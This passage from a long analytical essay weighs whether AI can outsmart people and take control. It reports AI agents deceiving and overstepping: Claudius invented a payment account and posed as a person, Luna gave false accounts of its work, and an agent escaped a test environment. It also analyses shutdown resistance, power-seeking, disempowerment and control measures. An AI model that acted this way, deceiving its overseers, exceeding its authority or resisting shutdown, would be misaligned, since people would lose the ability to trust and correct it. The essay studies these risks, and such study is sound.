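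*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* illustrates its case with a video game in which each 1,500 rating points triple a player's odds of winning. A top player who is 12,000 points ahead therefore has odds of 3^8, or 6,561 to 1. This example shows the effect of a huge advantage, not a slight one. The essay also defines intelligence as the ability to choose what happens despite opposition, which makes it true by definition that an AI more intelligent than all humans together would control events. The essay still needs to show that an AI would have even a small advantage, in the contests that matter, over people who work together against it. Chess can't show this because each player faces only one opponent, who gets no help.

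### The comparison with people who use AI

In their April 2025 essay on AI as a "normal technology", Narayanan and Kapoor object to comparing AI with unaided people. They want to compare people and AI by power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, rather than by intelligence. They argue that people have always increased their power by using tools, and that AI is another tool. They therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI.

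At the Jerusalem tournament, for example, the organisers had to rule out cheating because a player with an extra rook who secretly consulted a strong engine could have beaten Leela easily. Even titotal, who would almost certainly lose unaided, would almost certainly win with an engine.

The example also shows a weakness in the argument. That player would only move the pieces, so the contest would be between two engines. The player would also have to trust the engine to recommend good moves. That is safe in chess, but if the shop owner asked one AI for help against another, its advice might serve some goal other than hers. She would then gain less power from the tool than Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison suggests.

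They also made a testable prediction that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that their position depends on how AI and society affect each other, not on any particular impact. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be.

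### Persuasion

AI now persuades people better than human experts do, at least in short text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 7,000 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

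| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. No individual persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

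The AI's lead seems to come from how much information it provides. It wrote about 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it tied with the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell when a persuader was making things up.

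Whether this counts as outsmarting depends on whether speed is part of thinking better. In a real dispute speed would count, because nobody would slow the AI down unless they had thought of doing so. But the result suggests a defence. If the shop owner's AI sends her thirty reasons not to sell the investments, she can ask for the best three and have her accountant check them. Hackenburg and colleagues tested slower, shorter messages rather than this exact rule, but the rule would remove much of the same advantage.

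The fourth experiment used real money. Participants talked to either an AI or canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence, more than three times as much.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The fourth experiment had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. Fading would protect the owner if the AI needed her managers to stay on its side for a year, but not if it needed only one signature on a contract she couldn't cancel.

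Hidden persuasion has worked much less well. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single, openly persuasive conversation. An AI that wanted to change the owner's mind without revealing its aim might have similar trouble, although the experiment covered only one policy and lasted only eight weeks.

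Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion has not strictly failed, because it concerns persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Changing one's view of a policy is not acting against one's self-interest, and people who give a few pence to a good cause may be glad they did, even though it costs them something. But anyone who shared the prediction because they expected trained people to keep up with AI at persuasion in general should now give up that expectation for text conversations.

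These experiments compare persuaders with one another. The people being persuaded had no AI to check the claims or colleague to argue the other side. They were also volunteers with little to lose. An owner who could lose her savings might be harder to persuade, and so might someone who already distrusts the AI.

### Forecasting

Better predictions would help an AI in almost any conflict, since it could anticipate its opponents' actions. AI forecasts are usually compared with those of superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events.

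*FutureEval Spring Results* describes the method of the most informative recent contest, a series run by the forecasting website Metaculus. A team of ten professional forecasters and a team of ten AI bots answered the same 99 forecasting questions, such as what the price of petrol would be in a particular month. Metaculus chose the bots by their results on other questions and did not let them see the professionals' forecasts. The professionals could talk to one another and had three days for each question, while the bots had an hour and a half.

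For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A negative score means that the professionals did better. The averages have changed quickly:

| Period | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
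| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the professionals gave an 80 per cent chance to something that then happened, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 65 per cent, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it about 79.8 per cent. Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the latest gap was far too small to distinguish from luck. But professionals took the top four places in his ranking of individuals. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so people who rely on AI forecasts need to know which bots are good.

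Researchers reported a tie earlier on another test, ForecastBench. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described an AI system whose results were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported the same for several systems. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and similar websites.

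The human predictions in that comparison are out of date, however. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with today's AI. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that these forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. It cites research showing that teams of forecasters do better than individuals. The firm has an obvious interest in the result, but its objection is sound, and the institute acknowledges that the human predictions are out of date.

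An AI could also do well on market questions by copying the market. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and, after allowing for the number of comparisons, found none that reliably beat the price they had received. The superforecasters' median and Cassi's system both came close to doing so. A forecaster who matches the market is useful, but has no advantage over an opponent who can look up the same price.

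Trading profits would be better evidence of outsmarting, because traders who predict well take money from those who predict badly. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a start-up founder said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Founders whose bots lost money would have less reason to mention it, so this story doesn't show what AI traders usually achieve.

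As with persuasion, much of AI's strength comes from speed. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) describes changing his mind about his argument a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best people. He did so partly because an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. He works with an AI forecasting company, whose system once read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's documents. He still thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than people's, but now considers judgement less important, because people often use it only when a full analysis would take too long.

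De Neufville also notes that the best human forecasters already use AI to find information. Some contests between people and AI may therefore resemble the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor want, between AI alone and people with AI. If so, what the people add has become very hard to detect.

To win a conflict, someone also needs to forecast how the other side would respond to each possible move, which is not quite the same as forecasting single events. The owner's AI would have to predict what she will do if it delays a payment and what she will do if it doesn't. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought AI had since improved but was still behind the top superforecasters.

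Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, but narrowly. Bots have matched a team of trained people who were given more time, but they haven't meaningfully outperformed it. The bots' score changed too little between the spring and summer of 2026 to show whether they are still gaining on people.

### Long tasks and real work

An AI that wanted to take control of a firm would have to carry out a long plan, not just win an argument or predict an event. The research group METR measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that the best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now reaches up to 27 hours on a new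 set of harder tasks. METR estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The tasks mostly involve software. On the coding and optimisation tasks that METR also gave to skilled people, the models usually matched or beat the people.

A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, so it can't do them reliably. If a plan needed three such tasks, and success at one did not affect the others, the model would complete all three only one time in eight. That may be good enough for writing software, where somebody can run the program and try again, but it would be poor for a secret plan that the model's owner would stop as soon as she noticed one mistake.

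In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan warns of a big gap between models and products, and says that evaluating a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. Epoch AI tested how useful models are for its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks that its staff do and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

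GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent against the employees' standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

These are serious weaknesses for anyone trying to outwit an opponent who adapts. An AI that sticks to its first plan and overrates it should be easier to beat than its test scores suggest. But Epoch compared the models with specialists in the specialists' own jobs, and a shop owner facing an AI on a question of finance or contract law might not be a specialist.

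### Which opponents AI can outsmart

In games with fixed rules, AI can already outsmart people in the full sense, by beating an opponent who is trying to win. The chess engine Leela beats strong tournament players even after giving up a rook. It usually loses only to people who play almost perfectly, or who have enough extra pieces to keep the game simple.

In text conversations, AI can persuade strangers to adopt a view they opposed, and does so more often than the best human persuaders available. This is a limited form of outsmarting, since it works on individuals who have no help and the effect mostly wears off. In forecasting, the best AI systems are about as accurate as a team of experts. They would therefore have an advantage over most individuals, who predict much less well than experts, but they have not been shown to beat a well-organised group.

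None of these contests tests the sense of "outsmart" that matters most for the popular claim, in which an AI and people openly want different things and the people can use their money, colleagues, the law and AI of their own. Leela's opponents had extra pieces but no allies, and the people in the persuasion experiments had nothing to defend. There is good evidence that an AI could now defeat the shop owner in a debate about her investments, but no comparable evidence that it could defeat her, her accountant and her bank over a month.

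She also doesn't have to win the debate. If she still has the power to sell the investments, she can sell them even if she can't answer any of the AI's thirty arguments.

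## Working out how much control has been handed over

The fourth of the eight claims is that people have handed AI control of important decisions, or will do so, in a way they cannot easily reverse. An AI's ability does not determine how much control it has. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, observes that a brilliant analyst does not get signing rights on a company's treasury account, because ability and authority are separate. He thinks most firms that adopt AI settle both "with a single click".

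### Four questions to ask of any case

Control is a matter of degree, and four questions help to judge how much an AI has. What does it decide? Can people take control back, and what would they lose by doing so? Can they see what it decided and why? Is anyone left who could do the job? The table applies these questions to two imaginary cases, an AI that ranks loan applications for a bank and an AI that runs the whole hardware firm.

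| | Ranking loan applications | Running the hardware firm |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One kind of decision, affecting thousands of applicants | Prices, staff, suppliers and cash |
| Taking it back | The bank can stop using the ranking within days | The owner can switch the AI off in a minute, but its contracts still bind her |
| Seeing what it decided | The bank can store every ranking and compare it with later repayments | Thousands of decisions affect one another, and the AI writes the summaries |
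| Anyone left | Loan officers, if they still assess some applications themselves | Perhaps the owner, who has not dealt with a supplier for two years |

The bank's AI has less control on every row, but probably more than its official role suggests. Suppose 1,000 people apply each month and the officers read only the top 400 applications on the AI's list. The AI has refused the other 600 without human review. If the officers also approve nearly everything they read, either the AI ranks well or they have stopped checking. The bank can find out which by moving a few bad applications up the list and counting how many the officers catch.

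Taking back an AI's authority does not undo what it has already decided. The owner can take back control of leases in an afternoon, but a ten-year lease that the AI signed that morning still binds her. However clever the AI is, she can work out the most she could lose between checks by multiplying the largest sum it may commit in one decision by the number of decisions it may make a day and the number of days between checks. If it may approve refunds of up to £200, approves 50 a day and her accountant checks every 30 days, she could lose up to £300,000 before anyone notices. Weekly checks would reduce that to £70,000.

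A record of decisions may also show less than it seems to. The bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. It could find out by lending to a few low-ranked applicants chosen at random.

The last question matters more as time passes. If an officer needs half an hour for each application, 1,000 applications a month take 500 hours, which is full-time work for about three officers. A bank that has kept only one can still switch the AI off, but would then have to turn away most applicants. Taking back control has become much harder, even though the AI's permissions have not changed.

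### The argument from inferiority

Some people expect control to pass to AI simply because AI will be better at using it. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, written in 2024 by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, starts from the thought that human drivers may soon become rare because they are worse than the software. It then extends this to every use of human judgement:

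1. AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People will therefore give AI most decisions in which competence matters.
3. AI systems will often gain other decisions that nobody meant to give them, because they can manipulate situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future.
5. If people do not control the future, it will be bad by human values.

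The contests between AI and people support the first step for some kinds of decision but not others. But AI Impacts notes that the argument may also work if AI is merely cheaper or faster. A bank might hand its rankings to an AI that judges no better than its officers but costs a hundredth as much. People could therefore start handing over decisions long before AI makes better ones than they do.

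Counting decisions is a poor way to measure how much control people have handed over, because some decisions matter more than others. Software may already make most decisions, since it sorts email, routes phone calls and prices airline seats. A spam filter makes more decisions in a day than a shop owner makes in a year, but hers matter more. People keep some decisions for reasons unrelated to competence. A defendant may want a human judge, and a shop owner may enjoy choosing her stock. Such reasons probably matter least in business, where a firm loses money when its rivals make better decisions.

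The third step requires a goal as well as skill. An AI good enough at persuasion might talk the owner's managers into letting it approve its own spending, but only if it were pursuing something that made this worthwhile. An AI can also gain control without manipulating anyone. If the owner asks it to shortlist three suppliers out of forty, it rules out thirty-seven before she makes the final choice.

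AI Impacts lists one main counterargument, to the fourth step. People do not generally seem to lose power by owning software that is far superior to them, even when it makes many decisions while carrying out their wishes. A driver who lets a navigation program choose every turn still chooses the destination. A company's shareholders make hardly any of its decisions, but they can dismiss the board. People can hand over most decisions and keep control if they still set the aims, can judge the results and can replace the decision-maker.

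This is good evidence about the software people have owned so far, most of which does narrow jobs with results that are easy to check. The driver knows whether she has arrived, but she would find it much harder to know whether an AI had chosen the best ten-year strategy for her firm, because a bad strategy might look fine for most of that time.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, illustrated this difficulty in 2023 with an analogy that AI Impacts quotes. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it until he grows up. The company's value attracts many applicants, and because the boy has no adult allies, he cannot tell from interviews, trial periods or references which of them have his interests at heart and which only appear to. Cotra compares him to people who train an AI much smarter than themselves by rewarding behaviour that looks good to them.

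A made-up example shows why the boy's tests help him so little. Suppose one applicant in five is honest, and that 95 per cent of honest applicants and 90 per cent of dishonest ones pass his tests. An applicant who passes then has a 21 per cent chance of being honest, up from 20 per cent before the tests. If an adult ally designed tests that only 10 per cent of dishonest applicants could pass, and honest applicants passed as often as before, that chance would be 70 per cent.

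The analogy therefore depends heavily on the boy having no allies. People choosing an AI have some advantages that he lacks. They can run the same AI through thousands of trials, divide the job among several systems and hand over one task at a time. They can also use other AIs as advisers, which helps only if they have some reason to trust those advisers. But the boy will grow up and be able to judge his manager, while people may fall further behind AI.

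The fifth step does not follow from the fourth. An AI in control might look after people well, as a good guardian would look after the boy, so the quality of the future depends on the AI's goals. But the fifth step is true almost by definition for anyone who values self-determination for its own sake, because they will count losing it as bad even if the AI treats them well.

### Losing control without a contest

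In the argument from inferiority, AI still gains some of its power by manipulation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition alone could cause people to lose control permanently, even if AI improved only in small steps and never tried to take control.

Suppose the shop owner makes 3p of profit on each pound of sales. A rival hands its purchasing to an AI, saves 4p on each pound of sales and cuts its prices by the same amount. If she matches those prices without the savings, she loses a penny on every pound. So she hands over her own purchasing, whether or not she trusts the AI, and soon another rival automates hiring. Each owner has made a sensible choice and no AI has outsmarted anyone, but after a few rounds none of the owners can afford to take the decisions back.

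Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to whole societies. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. People also have more explicit kinds of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. If AI does most of the work, institutions will have less reason to care about people, and people will have less bargaining power to defend their votes. Losses of control in one area would add to losses in another. For example, firms grown rich from AI could lobby for laws that favour it, and AI-produced media could change what voters want.

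How far the history of automation counts against this argument depends on whether people will always be better or cheaper than AI at something important. When machines took over most farm work in the industrial countries, people there ended up richer and, on the whole, with more political rights. But farm workers moved into factories and offices, where employers still needed them, and the argument concerns an AI that could do the new jobs as well.

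People might also keep their power by owning the machines. Pensioners and landlords live on income from property without working, and few people would call them disempowered. But their property is safe only while courts and governments enforce their rights. A defender of *Gradual Disempowerment* could reply that these institutions might stop enforcing them once they no longer depended on the owners. Ownership also wouldn't help people who have no shares in AI companies.

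A harder objection is that if every AI reliably did what its user wanted, AIs could warn people who were losing control and help them agree on a remedy. Kulveit and colleagues do not think such AIs would be enough, because a group of firms or countries can reach a result that none of them wants. A business owner's AI might correctly warn her that her whole industry is becoming dependent on AI, but also correctly advise her that she will go bankrupt if she is the only one to stop using it.

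The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people can act together while they still have the power. Governments have sometimes stopped competition from producing results that nobody wanted, for example by banning child labour, which no single mill owner could easily afford to give up. Countries that fear one another find it harder to agree on such a ban. The argument describes a plausible way to lose control but gives no probability for it. If it is right, people could end up powerless without anyone being outsmarted, so the popular claim would not have come true.

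### Businesses run by AI

A few companies have tried handing a real business to an AI. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first of these trials, in which a version of Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The AI, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler.

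Claudius lost money, most steeply when it bought many metal cubes, which had become an office joke, and sold them for less than they had cost. It offered a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it said it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also claimed to be a person in a blue blazer who would deliver orders by hand.

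A second report under the same title, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a longer trial with newer models in San Francisco, New York and London. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, and it had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic found that these procedures helped a great deal, but that a second AI, added as chief executive to impose discipline, probably did not. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the chief executive tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. A bank that uses one AI to check another could have the same problem.

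People kept finding ways to trick both AIs. The AIs were about to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such deals. Another employee persuaded Claudius, without any evidence, that his colleagues had voted on a name for the chief executive. Claudius then announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the trial's supervisors had to take the job back from him.

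Claudius also once went beyond its authority. After hearing about shoplifting, it began negotiating to hire a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It backed down when an employee told it that it could not hire anyone. This was a very mild case, and it came from a mistake about its role, not from superior skill.

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to whole shops. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the company gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. According to blooloop, Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor for the shop, Andon Market. It also advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. Luna predicted a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, and early sales came to only about $2,000.

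Luna made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large orders for goods the shop did not need, including the candles in the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that Luna gave false accounts of what it had done, monitored its employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. An AI wrote that summary, so its details deserve some caution.

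Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas displayed its strangest purchases on a shelf for customers.

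By June 2026, these businesses had a standard arrangement in which a lead agent acts as chief executive and others handle purchasing, logistics and customers (Fortune, 2026). Andon Labs says the businesses have no human decision-makers. These AIs therefore have about as much control as anyone could give them on the first of the four questions, but much less on the other three. Andon Labs can end the trial at any time, though the lease on Andon Market would still have to be paid. The baristas can see what arrives in the boxes, and many people know how to run a café. In the office shop, Claudius could not pay for anything without going through a person.

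The trials are weak evidence about what AI can do now, because models have improved considerably since, but they are better evidence about how people hand over control. Andon Labs gave an AI a shop before any AI had shown that it could run one well, and in the office trial customers outsmarted the AI more often than the reverse. Anthropic's staff got used to having a business run by AI and found it "surprisingly normal". The first report also says that AI managers need not be perfect for firms to adopt them, if they compete with people at a lower cost.

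### What those in charge say people should keep

The companies that build and sell these systems now say publicly that people must stay in control. In September 2026, Microsoft released a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). According to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026), the code's overriding objective is that humans keep meaningful control over AI. It forbids models to try to evade human oversight, help anyone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or carry out offensive cyber operations. Microsoft was not yet using the draft to train its models, but planned to revise it by the end of the year and apply it from 2027.

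A code like this works only if the model follows it. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), proposes controls that do not rely on the model. He wants companies to treat an AI like a powerful employee who might make mistakes or come under someone else's influence, and "to separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". The limits on what a model can reach and do should therefore be set outside the model, where it cannot change them.

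Nadella's seven principles deal with three of the four questions. On scope, he says each organisation should decide for itself what a model may access and do. On taking control back, an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. On visibility, every meaningful action should leave a human-readable record that nobody can alter, because a model's account of its reasoning is not yet dependable. He also warns that using one model to watch another can produce "nested black boxes".

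None of the seven requires a company to keep people who could do the work themselves. Nadella says that no important outcome should depend on a single model, but a bank could satisfy that by using two models and no loan officers. If that bank pulled its emergency brake, it could not keep the models off for long, because it would have no staff to decide on loans.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "People should always be in control of the future" in a post that Free Press Journal's *People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future* (2026) quotes. He added that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence", and that this requirement should ultimately limit the progress of AI. Two weeks later, in an interview that EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) summarises, he said that control could pass to AI accidentally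 or deliberately, and called handing it over a "terrible idea".

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November 2026 to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a laboratory would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future.

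Nadella would limit an AI's authority, while Altman and Brockman would also limit its ability. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their reason: even if an AI shared our aims perfectly, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This is Cotra's worry about the boy who cannot judge his manager, and it applies even if the manager is honest.

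These statements come from companies that earn money when people hand decisions to AI, and some are still only proposals. OpenAI says it has already made a sacrifice by pausing work on its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. But as Constantin points out, its post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respected it or what would happen to one that did not. The limits would also apply only to laboratories and future systems, so they would not stop the shop owner from following a rival and handing her purchasing to an AI already on sale.

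## Checking whether the AI would act against people, and whether harm follows

A doctor usually knows far more medicine than her patient, who lets her choose the tests and the drugs. She doesn't outsmart him, because they both want him to get well. But if he wanted to stop treatment and she talked him into another course of injections for the fee, she would be outsmarting him. Similarly, a highly skilled AI with a lot of control doesn't outsmart people unless its aims conflict with theirs.

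The fifth of the eight claims is that an AI in control would use that control against what people want, and the sixth is that serious and lasting harm would follow. For both to be true, the AI must have aims of its own, meaning that it would keep pursuing them after people told it to stop or gave it another job. Those aims must also conflict with what people want, and the conflict must end in serious harm.

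Some of these can be true without the others. The AI that runs the hardware shops might have a lasting preference for round-number prices, which bothers nobody. Or it might prefer to keep investments that the owner wants to sell, and delay the sale by a day, which costs her only £50.

In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues separately that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong ones, and that this would be lethally dangerous. Dung's argument in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* has fewer steps. Dung argues that disempowering humanity would be useful for a wide range of misaligned goals, which are goals that people did not want the AI to have, and concludes that an AI with such goals will try to do it.

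### Why many goals favour staying switched on

Dung's argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that a few intermediate goals, such as getting money, gathering information and staying in operation, help an agent achieve almost any final goal. An AI told to sell more paint and an AI told to shorten queues have different goals, but neither can do its job after someone switches it off. Yann LeCun's point that an AI would have no built-in drive to preserve itself doesn't answer this argument, because the AI would avoid shutdown to achieve some other goal.

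*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a mathematical version of this argument. In the simplest case, suppose that if the shop owner's AI is switched off, the firm stays as it is. If the AI stays on, it can choose one of three other outcomes, which are more shops, cheaper paint or a larger cash reserve. If we pick its goal at random, with no bias towards any outcome, it is equally likely to value each of the four most, so staying on is best for its goal three times in four. If staying on led to 99 possible outcomes instead of three, it would be best 99 per cent of the time.

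The proof works by swapping values. A goal might give shutdown a value of 10 and the other three outcomes 5, 3 and 1. Swapping the 10 with the 5, the 3 or the 1 produces three new goals, all of which favour staying on. Turner and colleagues extended this reasoning to agents that move between many states and collect a reward in each. In many environments where shutdown is possible, most reward functions make it best to keep a range of options open. That is a majority of all possible goals, not necessarily of the goals that developers are likely to give an AI.

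The count also assumes that resisting shutdown always works. Suppose instead that an attempt succeeds with probability q and is worth nothing if it fails, and that the value of each outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best of three such values averages 0.75, so the chance that a random goal favours resisting is 0.75 × q. That chance is 75 per cent, as before, if success is certain, but 37.5 per cent if resistance works half the time and 7.5 per cent if it works one time in ten. Under these assumptions, most goals favour resisting only if the AI has more than a two-in-three chance of success. A dependable off switch therefore gives an AI less reason to resist, as well as making resistance harder.

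### From keeping options open to disempowering humanity

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that even if something is useful for many goals, an agent won't necessarily do anything to get it. He says money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe has to show both that an AI would want power and that it would care so little about people that it would permanently disempower them to get it.

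Thorstad argues that the premises shift between the steps of the argument. Turner and colleagues' result most naturally supports the claim that an AI already pursuing something catastrophic would resist being switched off, but it does not show that an AI would pursue something catastrophic. The meaning of "power" shifts too. In the theorem, an agent has power if it is well placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are, and Thorstad points out that these could be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. In the conclusion, power means control over people. To link the two, Turner and colleagues conjectured that the best policies would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

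Thorstad also objects to predicting an AI's choices by counting outcomes. Designers could replace shutdown with a "Dreamland", a large set of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the AI can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and staying in the world still leads to three outcomes, an AI with random goals would prefer Dreamland nine times in twelve. If AIs really would choose it, designers would have an easy way to make them safe. More plausibly, a sophisticated AI would see little difference between the Dreamland states, in which case the number of outcomes is a poor guide to its choices, including those about shutdown.

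A defender can reply that real-world outcomes differ in ways that matter to many goals. More shops and cheaper paint, for example, are different outcomes, not two descriptions of the same one. This partly saves the argument, but someone must then say which differences matter to the AI, which requires knowing something about its goals.

Thorstad's deepest objection is that nobody picks an AI's goals at random. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates more swaps that would make him a criminal, but it doesn't make him any more likely to become one.

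*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner himself has argued that trained systems do not optimise reward, which is a reason for caution about applying his theorem to them. It also describes how Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to bring the theory closer to practice by considering only goals that fit an AI's behaviour in training. They argued that an AI that learns one of these goals is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The dispute is then about how much training narrows the range of goals.

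Training does go wrong in simple systems. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes, which put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests. Thorstad thinks language models are much less prone to such errors because they understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

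### A partial defence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to earlier papers by Thorstad and another critic, Dmitri Gallow, and reaches a more favourable verdict. Tarsney defines power as the range of results an agent can bring about, including the chances it can give to each. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the position widens the range in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival is usually the more powerful position, because an agent that stays on can still decide to do nothing.

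But most real choices involve trade-offs, and there Tarsney proves that no definition of power can always predict what an agent with unknown goals will do. Suppose the hardware firm could end up in any of four ways. In one position, the AI can rule out any one outcome, and the other three are then equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, and each of the others then has a chance of one in six. The better position depends on how easily the AI is satisfied:

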